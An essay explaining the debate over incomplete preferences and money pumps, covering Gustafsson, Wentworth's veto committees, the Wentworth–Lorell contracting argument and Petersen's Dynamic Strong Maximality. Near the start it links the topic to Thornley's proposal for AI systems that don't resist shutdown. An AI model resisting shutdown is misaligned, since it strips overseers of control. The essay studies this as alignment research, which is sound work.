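# Wentworth, Lorell and Petersen on subagents and incomplete preferences

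## Incomplete preferences and the money pumps against them

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone torn between two careers may be in this position. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, assumes that preferences are complete, and philosophers and economists have long argued about whether rationality requires this. Much of the argument concerns money pumps, which are sequences of choices that leave an agent with something it considers worse than what it could have had.

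John Wentworth argued in 2019 that an agent with incomplete preferences can be consistent, and that a committee of utility maximizers, each holding a veto, is a good model of it. He changed his view in 2023, when he and David Lorell argued that the committee members would do better by striking deals with each other, and that those deals would fill in the missing preferences. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied that an agent can leave its preferences incomplete and still never follow a plan it can see is worse than another, provided it chooses between plans in the right way. The reply was prompted by the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown. That proposal relies on incomplete preferences, so it would be undermined if capable agents tend to complete them.

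### Indifference and gaps

One relation is enough to define everything else. Write X ≿ Y for "the agent weakly prefers X to Y", meaning that X is at least as good as Y by its lights. Asking the question in both directions gives four cases:

- X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X: the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y.
- Y ≿ X but not X ≿ Y: the agent strictly prefers Y.
- Both hold: the agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y.
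- Neither holds: the agent has a preferential gap, written X ∥ Y.

The completeness axiom says that the last case never happens. For all X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.

An agent that has to choose between two options will pick one whether it is indifferent between them or has a gap between them. Either relation could explain why it takes X on Monday and Y on Tuesday. The difference shows in how the agent reacts to a small improvement in one option. Thornley's first example is two pots of ten dollar bills each. An agent that likes money is indifferent between the pots, and one more bill in either pot settles the choice. In his second example, the options are a Fabergé egg and the agent's own long-lost wedding album, and the agent prefers neither. It prefers the egg with a dollar bill added to the egg alone, but it may well still not prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. If so, it has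 a gap between the egg and the album. If it were indifferent between them and its preferences were transitive, anything better than the egg would also be better than the album.

From here on, A is the egg, A+ is the egg plus a dollar, A- is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A and A to A-, and has a gap between B and each of the other three.

A gap might be so delicate that any change at all would close it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending the axioms of expected utility theory, treats that case as indifference. He reasons that if an agent satisfies expected utility theory, relabelling all its indifferences as gaps makes it no easier to exploit. Completeness therefore has no practical content unless gaps can survive small changes.

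An agent with a gap that does survive small changes cannot be an expected utility maximizer. Such a maximizer has a function u that gives every final outcome a number, and it weakly prefers X to Y exactly when

Σ u(o) p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under option X. Both sides are real numbers, and of any two real numbers one is at least as large as the other. So the maximizer always has X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, which is completeness. Trying to force the egg and the album into this form shows what goes wrong. The agent strictly prefers neither A nor B, so u(A) = u(B). It strictly prefers neither A+ nor B, so u(A+) = u(B). But then u(A+) = u(A), and the function has lost the agent's preference for an extra dollar.

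Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one came to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. On this reading, completeness is a more modest demand than it can sound, because a rational agent doesn't need to have already formed an opinion about every pair of things in the universe.

### Two small trees

The classic money pump targets cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's version, a job candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. A dean who knows this charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

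A candidate who foresees the whole scheme can refuse some of the swaps, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship for $20, with no further offers if they accept. If the candidate declines, the dean offers the associate post for free, and if they decline that too, the assistant post. The candidate reasons backward from the last offer, where they would take the assistant post over the full professorship. Knowing this, they would take the associate post at the second offer, and knowing that, they pay the $20 at the first. They could have kept the full professorship for nothing by declining every offer. Gustafsson calls a pump like this forcing, because rationality requires the agent to go along at each step.

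The case is less straightforward when the agent has a gap. In 1997 Ruth Chang suggested a decision tree that Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent starts with A and knows in advance what choices it will face. It can keep A, with no further choices, or give up A for a choice between B and A-. The sweetening tree is the same but with A+ in place of A-.

| Tree | Keep A | Give up A, take B | Give up A, take the other option |
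|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | A | B | A-, worse than A |
| Sweetening | A, worse than A+ | B | A+ |

Each tree has exactly one dominated outcome, meaning one strictly worse than another the agent could have reached. In the souring tree, the agent reaches it by giving up A and then taking A-, which leaves it a dollar worse off. Giving up A doesn't go against its preferences, because it can still get B and doesn't prefer A to B. Taking A- over B doesn't go against them either. But nothing forced it to do this, since it could have kept A, or taken B after giving up A.

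In the sweetening tree, the agent misses a free dollar by keeping A. If it gives up A, it might end up choosing B, which it doesn't prefer to A, so an agent that thinks one step at a time finds no decisive reason to give A up. Again, its preferences allow the mistake without requiring it. A pump is non-forcing when no step is irrational but at least one step isn't rationally required.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if it is immune to all forcing money pumps, and opportunistic if it is also immune to the non-forcing ones, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An agent that picks arbitrarily wherever it has a gap is not opportunistic in either tree.

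Nate Soares reconstructs an exchange with Wentworth in which the same distinction comes up, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. If a system refuses to trade one of its mushrooms for one pepper, and also refuses to trade one of its peppers for two mushrooms, nobody can use those refusals to drain its resources. But accepting both trades would have left it with one more mushroom.

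Petersen proves that even an agent with no foresight is unexploitable when it faces no uncertainty, so long as its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. To force such an agent from A down to A-, an exploiter needs the agent to strictly prefer each new option to the one it holds. Those preferences would form a cycle with the agent's preference for A over A-. Most of the dispute about agents with incomplete preferences therefore concerns opportunism.

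### Gustafsson's case against gaps

In a non-forcing pump, the agent might lose a dollar but doesn't have to. Gustafsson concedes that this makes the pump a poor business plan, because the exploiter may end up having only traded the album for the egg, which need not profit the exploiter or hurt the agent. He still thinks the souring tree shows a failure of rationality.

If the agent gives up A and ends up with A-, it has knowingly paid a dollar for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson assumes that this is irrational. He argues that if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, the fault must lie in a particular choice, because nobody can choose a whole sequence at once. A rule that prohibited the sequence but none of its steps would never require the agent to do anything differently at any point.

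Gustafsson concludes that the mistake is giving up A, because the later choice of A- over B is rational. By then A is gone, and he holds that only the options still open should count, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. The agent has a preferential gap between those options, so it may choose either. Since the rationality of a choice now can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, giving up A is a mistake even if the agent goes on to take B.

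Wlodek Rabinowicz has offered a counterexample to the inference from a bad sequence to a bad choice. In it, an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one running B, A, A- from best to worst and the other A, A-, B. Swapping A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping B for A- is an improvement on the second, but the two swaps together are a loss on both. Each choice seems defensible, and only the combination doesn't. Gustafsson answers that the example relies on an agent that considers each trade in isolation, and that repairing it doesn't help because a ban on the combination still gives the agent no guidance at any particular moment.

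If giving up A is always a mistake, as he concludes, a rational agent keeps A and avoids being money-pumped in the souring tree. Gustafsson generalizes this into a rule he calls precautionary backward induction. An agent should not choose X over Y if something X might rationally lead to is worse than something Y might lead to, and nothing Y might lead to is worse than anything X might lead to. The rule also protects the agent in the sweetening tree, where giving up A can't turn out worse than keeping it and might turn out better, so the agent gives it up. To argue against preferential gaps, he therefore needs a money pump that works on agents who follow this rule, and he builds one that uses the rule itself.

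For this he assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so that if the agent's gap survives taking a dollar from the egg it also survives taking some amount, say a dollar, from the album. The agent holds the egg and knows that an exploiter will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

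At the fourth offer, the agent has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1, so it might accept or decline. Declining the third offer therefore risks ending with the album minus $1 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the album, so a cautious agent takes the album. The second offer is then in effect a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album. The agent has a gap there too, so it might choose either. Declining the first offer therefore risks the egg minus $2 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg minus $1. So the agent pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free by declining all four offers. Gustafsson adds that if the gaps are robust enough, an exploiter can chain such rounds together and extract a large sum.

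This is a forcing pump, but an unusual one, in that the cautious agent pays because it can't rely on its own later choices. An agent with no foresight would refuse the first offer, since it prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar. One could object that an agent certain of how it would break ties can rely on its later choices. Gustafsson replies that certainty changes nothing, because his argument for caution has no premise about the agent's beliefs. He allows that the argument fails if departing from the tie-breaking rule would be irrational, but that would contradict separability, which he defends later in the book against the view that agents may rationally stick to a plan.

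The money pump therefore depends heavily on separability. An agent that refused to take anything worse than what it had already turned down, as Thornley suggests and as Petersen's rule in effect requires, would violate separability and could keep the egg for free. The charge that such an agent is honouring a sunk cost seems fairly weak. The sunk cost fallacy usually leaves people worse off, as when they sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. But an agent choosing between B and A- doesn't prefer A- to B, so by its own standards it loses nothing by letting its history decide. Gustafsson's question of why the past should matter at all is still fair.

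His claims are also about what rationality requires, and he says it is irrelevant how likely anyone is to meet a money pump. Wentworth, Lorell and Petersen are concerned with a different question, which is whether a capable artificial agent would in practice end up with complete preferences.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on completeness. His pump for transitivity assumes completeness, and his pump for independence, the axiom governing how preferences carry over to lotteries, assumes completeness and transitivity. His argument for continuity, which he admits is only almost a money pump, assumes all the other axioms. His case against cyclic preferences doesn't need completeness, but if the four-offer pump fails, the book gives no money-pump argument that an agent with incomplete preferences should satisfy any of these three axioms.

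## Wentworth and Lorell: committees with vetoes, and contracts that remove them

Wentworth came to incomplete preferences through financial markets. It is very hard to take money from a market reliably, and people often take the coherence theorems of decision theory to imply that a system nobody can take money from must be maximizing some utility function. Wentworth recalled on the AXRP podcast in 2022 that he had asked what a market's utility function would be. He then found a result in economics, called the nonexistence of a representative agent, that even an ideal market generally has none. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he proposed modeling such systems as veto committees, whose members he called subagents.

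### A committee for a pizza

Wentworth's example is an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It never trades pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. He draws these preferences as a graph, with arrows from cheese to each topping and from each topping to the pizza with both. The agent prefers Y to X exactly when a path of arrows leads from X to Y. No path leads from pepperoni to mushroom or back, so the agent prefers neither to the other. Wentworth calls preferences consistent when their graph has no cycles, as here, because that rules out the classic money pump.

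He also takes the gap to mean that the agent keeps whichever topping it already has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as the swaps were free. The definition of a gap alone doesn't determine what the agent does, and this later caused some confusion. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth observed that Petersen and Thornley take "no preference" to mean that the agent picks arbitrarily, while he takes it to mean that the agent won't trade either option for the other.

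Because the graph has no cycles, one can list the pizzas so that every arrow points forward (a topological sort) and use each pizza's position as its utility. One such list gives cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. Whenever the agent has a preference, it prefers the option with the higher number, but a higher number doesn't guarantee a preference, since the agent won't swap pepperoni for mushroom. The list works equally well with those two reversed. Wentworth objects that either list implies a preference between them that nobody has discovered yet, when the agent may really prefer to keep whichever pizza it has.

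The committee uses both lists at once and gives one to each member.

| Pizza | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

A member approves a swap if it doesn't lower that member's utility, and the committee swaps only if every member approves. Any swap away from cheese raises both members' utilities, so the committee makes it. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom lowers member 1's utility from 2 to 1, so member 1 vetoes it, and member 2 vetoes the reverse swap.

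The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members that can reproduce it in this way. For the pizzas it is two, because a single member would have to rank one topping above the other or be indifferent between them. Adding olives as a third topping makes eight possible pizzas, and the committee needs three members if the agent prefers one pizza to another only if the first has all the toppings of the second and more. Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences. A finite committee is enough for any finite set of options, though an infinite set may need an infinite one.

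Different committees can represent the same preferences. Petersen, relying on a representation theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley, counts five members for a case with the structure of A+, A and B. These are all the complete rankings that keep A+ above A, with B above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. Wentworth answered that this was overkill, since the rankings with B at the top and B at the bottom already reproduce the preferences.

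Wentworth suspected that the committee model might describe how human minds actually work. He bet that an AI working out someone's preferences from a complete brain scan would find something closer to several optimizers negotiating than to a single one.

### Hidden state

The committee model can also represent preferences that depend on history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we record only which city the traveller is in, these preferences look contradictory. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each way of arriving. The traveller can't move between these states and so can't have a preference between them, which makes the preferences incomplete rather than contradictory.

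In a market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Wentworth's example on AXRP was a group of traders who together hold 100 Apple and 100 Google shares and later hold 150 of each. They might then be willing to exchange the shares one for one or two for one, depending on the trades they made along the way, because some trades enrich the people who like Apple and others enrich the people who like Google.

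He had no numbers to hand for that example, but Soares's dialogue supplies some for a market with two traders. If p is a trader's stock of peppers and m their stock of mushrooms, then

u_Alice = log₁₀ p + ½ log₁₀ m

u_Bob = ½ log₁₀ p + log₁₀ m

Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. In each case below, one trader owns nearly everything, so the decision is effectively theirs.

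| Main owner | Peppers and mushrooms before | After | Utility before | Utility after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 30,000 and 20,000 | 55,000 and 10,000 | 6.63 | 6.74 | Accept |
| Bob | 120,000 and 20,000 | 145,000 and 10,000 | 6.84 | 6.58 | Refuse |
| Bob | 30,000 and 20,000 | 55,000 and 10,000 | 6.54 | 6.37 | Refuse |

The top two rows are Soares's. They differ in the number of peppers as well as in who owns them, so an outsider could tell the two markets apart by counting the peppers. In the bottom row, Bob has exactly what Alice had in the top row. The goods and the offer are the same in those two rows, but the market's answer is still different.

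Soares also sets the same price in both of his markets, three peppers for a mushroom. With these utility functions, Alice would stop trading at that price when she had six peppers per mushroom, and Bob when he had one and a half, but the dialogue has these figures reversed. Once their holdings are corrected, both refuse the offer because it pays less than the market price. His point still holds with a different offer. If each had 20,000 mushrooms, and peppers in the corrected ratios, Alice would accept 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms and Bob would not.

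All of this concerns definite outcomes. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth conjectured that under uncertainty, a committee whose members have probabilities as well as utilities would serve the same purpose, but he called this "a wide-open problem" that he hadn't started on.

### What the vetoes cost

The committee can be tested on the souring and sweetening trees. Two members are enough for the egg and the album. Let their utilities, with member 1's first, be (1, 2) for A-, (2, 3) for A, (3, 4) for A+ and (4, 1) for B. Both members prefer A+ to A and A to A-, but member 1 ranks B highest and member 2 ranks it lowest. Since the veto rule applies to swaps away from something the committee already holds, we can treat each tree as two swaps. The first is A for B. The second is B for A- in the souring tree and B for A+ in the sweetening tree.

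In the souring tree, the first swap would take member 2 from 3 to 1, so member 2 vetoes it. The committee keeps A and loses nothing. In the sweetening tree, member 2 vetoes the first swap for the same reason and the committee again keeps A, but this time it misses A+, which both members prefer to A. Starting with B wouldn't have helped, because member 1 would have vetoed the swap to A+.

The committee is unexploitable but not opportunistic. Wentworth wrote in 2019 that his pizza committee doesn't throw away resources, which is true only if passing up a free dollar doesn't count as throwing it away. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth accepts the distinction and defends the weaker property, unexploitability. He says systems that control valuable resources tend to be hard to drain because competitors would otherwise drain them, but he sees no equally strong reason for them to lose their dependence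 on history. In his view, opportunism disappears as soon as agents are combined into a group.

### Soares's objection

Soares first replies that Wentworth describes the market's outcomes too coarsely. A market's preferences can depend on who gets the peppers as well as how many there are, and once outcomes include that information, they include the state that was previously hidden.

Wentworth answers that the fuller description still leaves gaps, and gives two trades as an example. Alice vetoes the first, in which she would lose 1 pepper and Bob would gain 2 mushrooms. Bob vetoes the second, in which Alice would gain 3 peppers and he would lose 2 mushrooms, so neither trade happens.

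Together, though, the trades leave Bob where he started and Alice 2 peppers ahead. Soares says that in real life Alice and Bob would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each a pepper better off. Wentworth objects that, by a theorem, a group of agents isn't itself an agent. Soares replies that the theorem may hold for the agents economists write about, but not for agents smart enough to make this kind of deal.

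Wentworth had come fairly close to this idea in 2019. In *Why Subagents?*, he let the members of a market trade among themselves in response to an outside offer, so that nobody would lose by accepting it. But he assumed that they would never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. Soares's deal links two outside offers, and Alice redistributes wealth when she hands over the pepper.

Wentworth points out that the deal needs a side channel, meaning some way for Alice and Bob to trade at prices other than the market's. Soares thinks they would fight to establish one, and that they can sometimes manage without. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that one of two trades is coming, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. They can't make payments to each other. If they wait to see which trade arrives, whoever stands to lose the dollar vetoes it, and neither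 gets anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever one comes, each expects to gain

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1 = $499,999.50.

The same kind of agreement solves the problem in the sweetening tree. Member 2 gives up its veto on the swap from A to B, and in return member 1 promises not to block the swap from B to A+. The committee moves from (2, 3) to (3, 4), and both members gain. The deal fills in a missing preference in the sense that an observer who saw only the second swap would conclude that the committee prefers A+ to B.

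### From deals to a single utility function

In the dialogue, Wentworth calls this "something of an update". In June 2023, he and Lorell published *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues against the 2019 view. This account of their argument relies on the dialogue and on later comments by Wentworth and Petersen, not on the post itself. According to Petersen, they argued that preferential gaps lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies, and that an agent which avoids such strategies must be maximizing utility. In committee terms, the members would keep making deals until together they acted like one utility maximizer.

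Some standard mathematics from welfare economics explains why deals would lead there. Suppose the members have used up every deal that would help one of them without hurting another. No alternative to the plan they have settled on is then better for one member and at least as good for the rest. If the members can also agree to decide things by lottery, there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative and not both zero, for which the plan maximizes

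w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

This sum gives every option a single number, so the agent can compare any two options. With equal weights, pepperoni and mushroom both score 3, and the pizza agent becomes indifferent between them. With weights of 2 and 1, pepperoni scores 5 and mushroom scores 4, so the agent prefers pepperoni.

In the dialogue, Wentworth raises the problem that the mathematics doesn't determine the weights. A utility function has no natural scale, so doubling all of Alice's numbers leaves her preferences the same but makes the group's total favour her more. Soares agrees that the utility functions alone can't determine the bargain, and says it also depends on something like what each party considers fair. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. He suggests that the fair point gives each player a utility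 halfway between those of their best and worst deals. Rescaling anyone's utility doesn't move this point.

The members need both a bargain they all accept and a way to hold each other to it. In the sweetening tree, once the committee has B, member 1 has its favourite option and would lose a point by moving on to A+. It would do better to break its promise, and a member 2 that foresaw this would never have given up its veto. Similarly, Alice could accept both trades and keep the extra pepper. Soares thinks sufficiently sophisticated agents can cooperate in his million-dollar case even without side payments, but the lack of enforcement is a serious obstacle for ordinary bargainers.

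The members need foresight as well. Member 2 gives up its veto only because it expects the offer of A+ to follow. Say the offer comes with probability q, the committee is stuck with B otherwise, and the numbers also measure how the members feel about risk. Member 2 then agrees only if

4q + 1(1 − q) > 3,

which means that q has to be above two-thirds. Member 1 needs no persuading, since it prefers both B and A+ to A.

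In the dialogue, Wentworth replies that many real systems don't meet these conditions. He says that nothing Soares has said will get the pancreas and the thalamus to trade ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, at anything other than the going rate, and that even the best financial markets consist of people who coordinate poorly. Soares agrees that many of today's optimizers are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. He doesn't think this matters much for AI alignment, because he expects the AI systems he is concerned about to be capable enough to take sure gains. Wentworth still hopes to learn things from bacteria and markets that also apply to humans and AI.

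### Agents with no members

Enforcement should be a smaller problem for a single agent, which has no separate members who might cheat each other. But the argument holds only if such an agent would want to do what the committee does. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth says he uses subagents because they make the problem easier to think about. He suggests that if a committee's members would trade their way to more complete preferences, a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would commit in advance to acting the same way, though he adds that he never worked through the math. Another commenter suggests that the agent could notice that its preferences split into parts, and trade these off against each other to gain resources without setting any of them back.

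Petersen objects that a group of bargaining agents differs from a single agent with incomplete preferences, and he asks for a case in which the agent itself strictly prefers the commitment to what it would otherwise have done. The sweetening tree shows why this request is fair. Member 2 insists on a guarantee of A+ because it would be worse off with B than with A. The single agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it lacks that reason to insist on A+. To avoid missing the free dollar, it only has to rule out keeping A, and it can then take either A+ or B. Wentworth's translation therefore needs a further argument for why the agent would commit to A+ in particular, since a rule that only excludes dominated plans, like the one Petersen proposes, would protect it just as well.

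## Petersen's rule for choosing between incomparable plans

Thornley had already proposed a simple rule of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023): an agent with gaps should never choose an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the souring tree, an agent with this policy can give up A for B, but it won't take A-.

Thornley argues that the policy can't force the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can reason backward from its later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. To make it act against a preference, the policy would have to forbid B for being worse than A and leave only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too. But an agent that foresaw this would never have turned down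 A. Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger decision trees.

The argument relies on the agent foreseeing its later options. If an agent gave up A expecting B, and then found only A- and something even worse on offer, the policy would allow neither. Thornley answers that a loss in such a case comes from the agent's lack of knowledge and needn't reflect badly on its preferences.

As worded, the policy also doesn't help in the sweetening tree. An agent that keeps A gives up its chance of A+ by that same choice, so it hasn't previously turned down anything better than A. Petersen's rule covers both trees because it compares whole plans, starting before the agent's first choice.

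### Striking out options

Petersen takes his starting point from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, says that a chain of weak preferences never leads back to a strict one:

if x₁ ≿ x₂, x₂ ≿ x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ ≿ xₙ, then not xₙ ≻ x₁.

Transitivity would also require that x₁ ≿ xₙ, so the agent would have to be able to compare the two ends of the chain. Bradley thinks this is too much to ask of an agent with gaps in its preferences. His example is a teacher who knows three students' scores only as ranges.

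| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as a tie in that subject. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and they tie in English. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equal, since each is clearly better at one subject, and leaves Ann and Carol unranked, since neither is clearly better at either subject. This ranking violates transitivity but not Suzumura consistency. The labels are debatable, because Bob and Carol seem more like the unranked pair and Ann and Carol more like the equal one. But swapping the labels wouldn't restore transitivity, because Carol would be equal to Ann, who ranks above Bob, yet Carol and Bob would be unranked.

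The usual choice rule for incomplete preferences, maximality, lets an agent choose anything unless it strictly prefers something else on the menu. If the teacher had one prize to give, maximality would allow Ann or Carol. That is odd, because the teacher ranks Carol level with Bob, and Bob is out of the running. Bradley's alternative, strong maximality, strikes out Carol as well. For a menu M, define

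E₀ = {x in M : y ≻ x for some y in M}

Eₖ₊₁ = {x in M : x ~ y for some y in Eₖ}.

The agent may choose anything on the menu that is in none of these sets. Here Bob is in E₀ and Carol is in E₁, so Ann gets the prize.

Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. He also proves that it agrees with ordinary maximality when preferences are transitive. The preferences over the egg and the album are transitive, so in the two trees the agent only has to rule out any option that is strictly worse than another.

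### Looking back at earlier plans

Striking out options one choice at a time doesn't rule out A- in the souring tree, because once the agent has given up A, only B and A- are left, and neither is worse than the other. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), therefore adds a look-back condition. A plan is permissible at a given point in the tree if it is strongly maximal among the plans still open, and no other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

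B is more choiceworthy than A- because B was an acceptable plan at the start and A- wasn't, given that the agent could have kept A. "More choiceworthy" therefore can't just mean "strictly preferred", since the agent never preferred B to A-.

| Tree | Acceptable at the start | Still open after giving up A | Permissible then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | A or B | B or A- | B |
| Sweetening | B or A+ | B or A+ | B or A+ |

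So in the souring tree, the agent can keep A or end up with B. In the sweetening tree, it has to give up A but can then take B or A+. It never ends up with the dominated outcome in either tree, and it still has a preferential gap between B and the versions of A.

The look-back condition only selects among plans that are acceptable now, so it never requires the agent to act against a current preference. It also works better than Thornley's policy after unpleasant surprises. If every plan still available was unacceptable at the start, the condition rules none of them out, and the agent picks from the best of them.

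DSM also blocks Gustafsson's four-offer pump, but violates separability in doing so. At the start, the acceptable plans are to keep the egg or swap it for the album, both for free. If the agent reaches the fourth offer, it declines to pay a dollar for the album, because that plan is worse than one it had earlier. It can therefore rely on itself to keep the egg, so it has no reason to pay for protection at the first offer.

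### What Petersen proves

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should handle a sequence of choices, so Petersen considers several kinds of agent. A myopic agent looks only at the choice in front of it. At each choice, a naive agent picks its favourite plan from those still open, without predicting what it will choose later. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backward from them.

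| Proposition | Agent and rule | Setting | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, strong maximality | Certainty | Unexploitable |
| 2 | Naive, DSM | Certainty | Earlier and later selves agree on which plans are acceptable |
| 3 | Naive, DSM | Uncertainty, if probabilities don't depend on plans | The same agreement |
| 5 | Sophisticated, DSM | Certainty | Reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Sophisticated, DSM | Uncertainty, even if probabilities depend on plans | The same agreement |

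Proposition 2 implies that a naive agent using DSM can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others, which makes it opportunistic. Petersen calls this result unsurprising under certainty. The results under uncertainty need more assumptions.

Propositions 3 and 6 both assume that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree. They also assume that it treats a plan as a set of instructions, one for each way events might turn out, and values the plan by weighting each continuation by its probability. Proposition 3 also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This assumption fails in transparent versions of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor decides whether to put money in a see-through box by predicting what the agent will do when it sees the box. Petersen notes that the same restriction applies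 to naive agents with complete preferences. Proposition 6 removes the restriction by having the agent work backward.

An agent that works backward can't predict how it will choose between tied or incomparable continuations. Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz that splits the decision tree into versions, one for each continuation the agent might choose, and then compares the solutions. This procedure doesn't guarantee opportunism if the agent uses strong maximality alone (Proposition 4).

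The souring tree illustrates the problem. In the version where the agent would take A- at the end, it foresees this and keeps A. In the version where it would take B, it may give up A. But if it gives up A intending to take B and then reconsiders its options, strong maximality also permits A-.

Petersen traces the failure to strong maximality's lack of a property called Set Expansion. Under a rule with this property, if two options are acceptable in a small menu and one of them is acceptable in a larger menu, the other is too. Strong maximality accepts both B and A- when they are the only options, but if A is added it accepts B and rejects A-. Backward induction evaluates each choice using the smaller menu, so A- can be accepted at the last choice even though it is rejected in the tree as a whole. The look-back condition makes the decision depend on the larger menu again.

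A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and then carries it out. By construction, it never carries out a plan that was worse than another from an earlier point of view, so Petersen gives no formal derivation for this case. But sticking to the plan may require the agent to act against its preferences at the time. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes the psychological feasibility of this as a fundamental problem. A DSM agent needs less resolve, since it uses its history only to settle choices that its current preferences leave open.

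In a later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, Petersen looks for the most permissive choice rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

### What Wentworth and Lorell assumed

Petersen accepts that some agents with incomplete preferences play dominated strategies. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he says that Wentworth and Lorell implicitly assume such an agent. As he reads them, the agent looks only one step ahead, treats any later choice as some default outcome, and leaves its own default only for something it prefers. It keeps A in the sweetening tree because it sees giving up A as just a move to B.

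An agent can avoid dominated strategies by looking further ahead and using a different choice rule, without filling in any missing preferences. Petersen concludes that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't imply maximizing utility.

The diagnosis fits the veto committee of 2019 well, since the committee keeps A for the same reason. It is a less complete answer to the contracting argument, in which the members look ahead and make deals based on what they foresee. DSM gives a single agent another way to avoid the loss, but it doesn't show that a committee would choose it over a contract.

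Wentworth has also suspected that small decision trees prove little, because they implicitly assign zero probability to most possible trades. He expects the counterexamples to matter less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen replies that his results assume nothing about the size or complexity of the tree. That seems right about the propositions, provided the agent can represent its situation as a tree.

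### Dominance when a coin decides

Under certainty, one plan dominates another if the agent strictly prefers its outcome. It is less obvious how to define dominance when outcomes are uncertain. One option is to compare plans state by state, so that a plan dominates another if it does at least as well whatever happens and strictly better in some event. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* uses a similar definition.

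With incomplete preferences, this test can miss an improvement that looks obvious. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss a puzzle called opaque sweetening. Let B+ be the album plus a dollar, and suppose the agent has a gap between either version of the egg and either version of the album. A fair coin decides the outcomes of two gambles.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
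|---|---|---|
| Unsweetened | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

Both gambles give an even chance of the egg or the album, and the sweetened one always adds a dollar. Stochastic Dominance, a principle that depends only on the chances of each outcome, therefore requires the agent to prefer the sweetened gamble. But the agent has a gap between B+ and A if the coin lands heads, and between A+ and B if it lands tails. Because the agent doesn't prefer the sweetened outcome in either case, another principle, Statewise Maximality, allows it to have no preference between the gambles.

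The committee's utilities can settle what Petersen's agent would do. They were (2, 3) for A, (3, 4) for A+ and (4, 1) for B, and we can give B+ the values (5, 2). The expected utilities are

Unsweetened: ½(2, 3) + ½(4, 1) = (3, 2)

Sweetened: ½(5, 2) + ½(3, 4) = (4, 3).

Both members prefer the sweetened gamble. The particular numbers don't matter, because for any utility function u that ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, the sweetened gamble is better by

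½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)] > 0.

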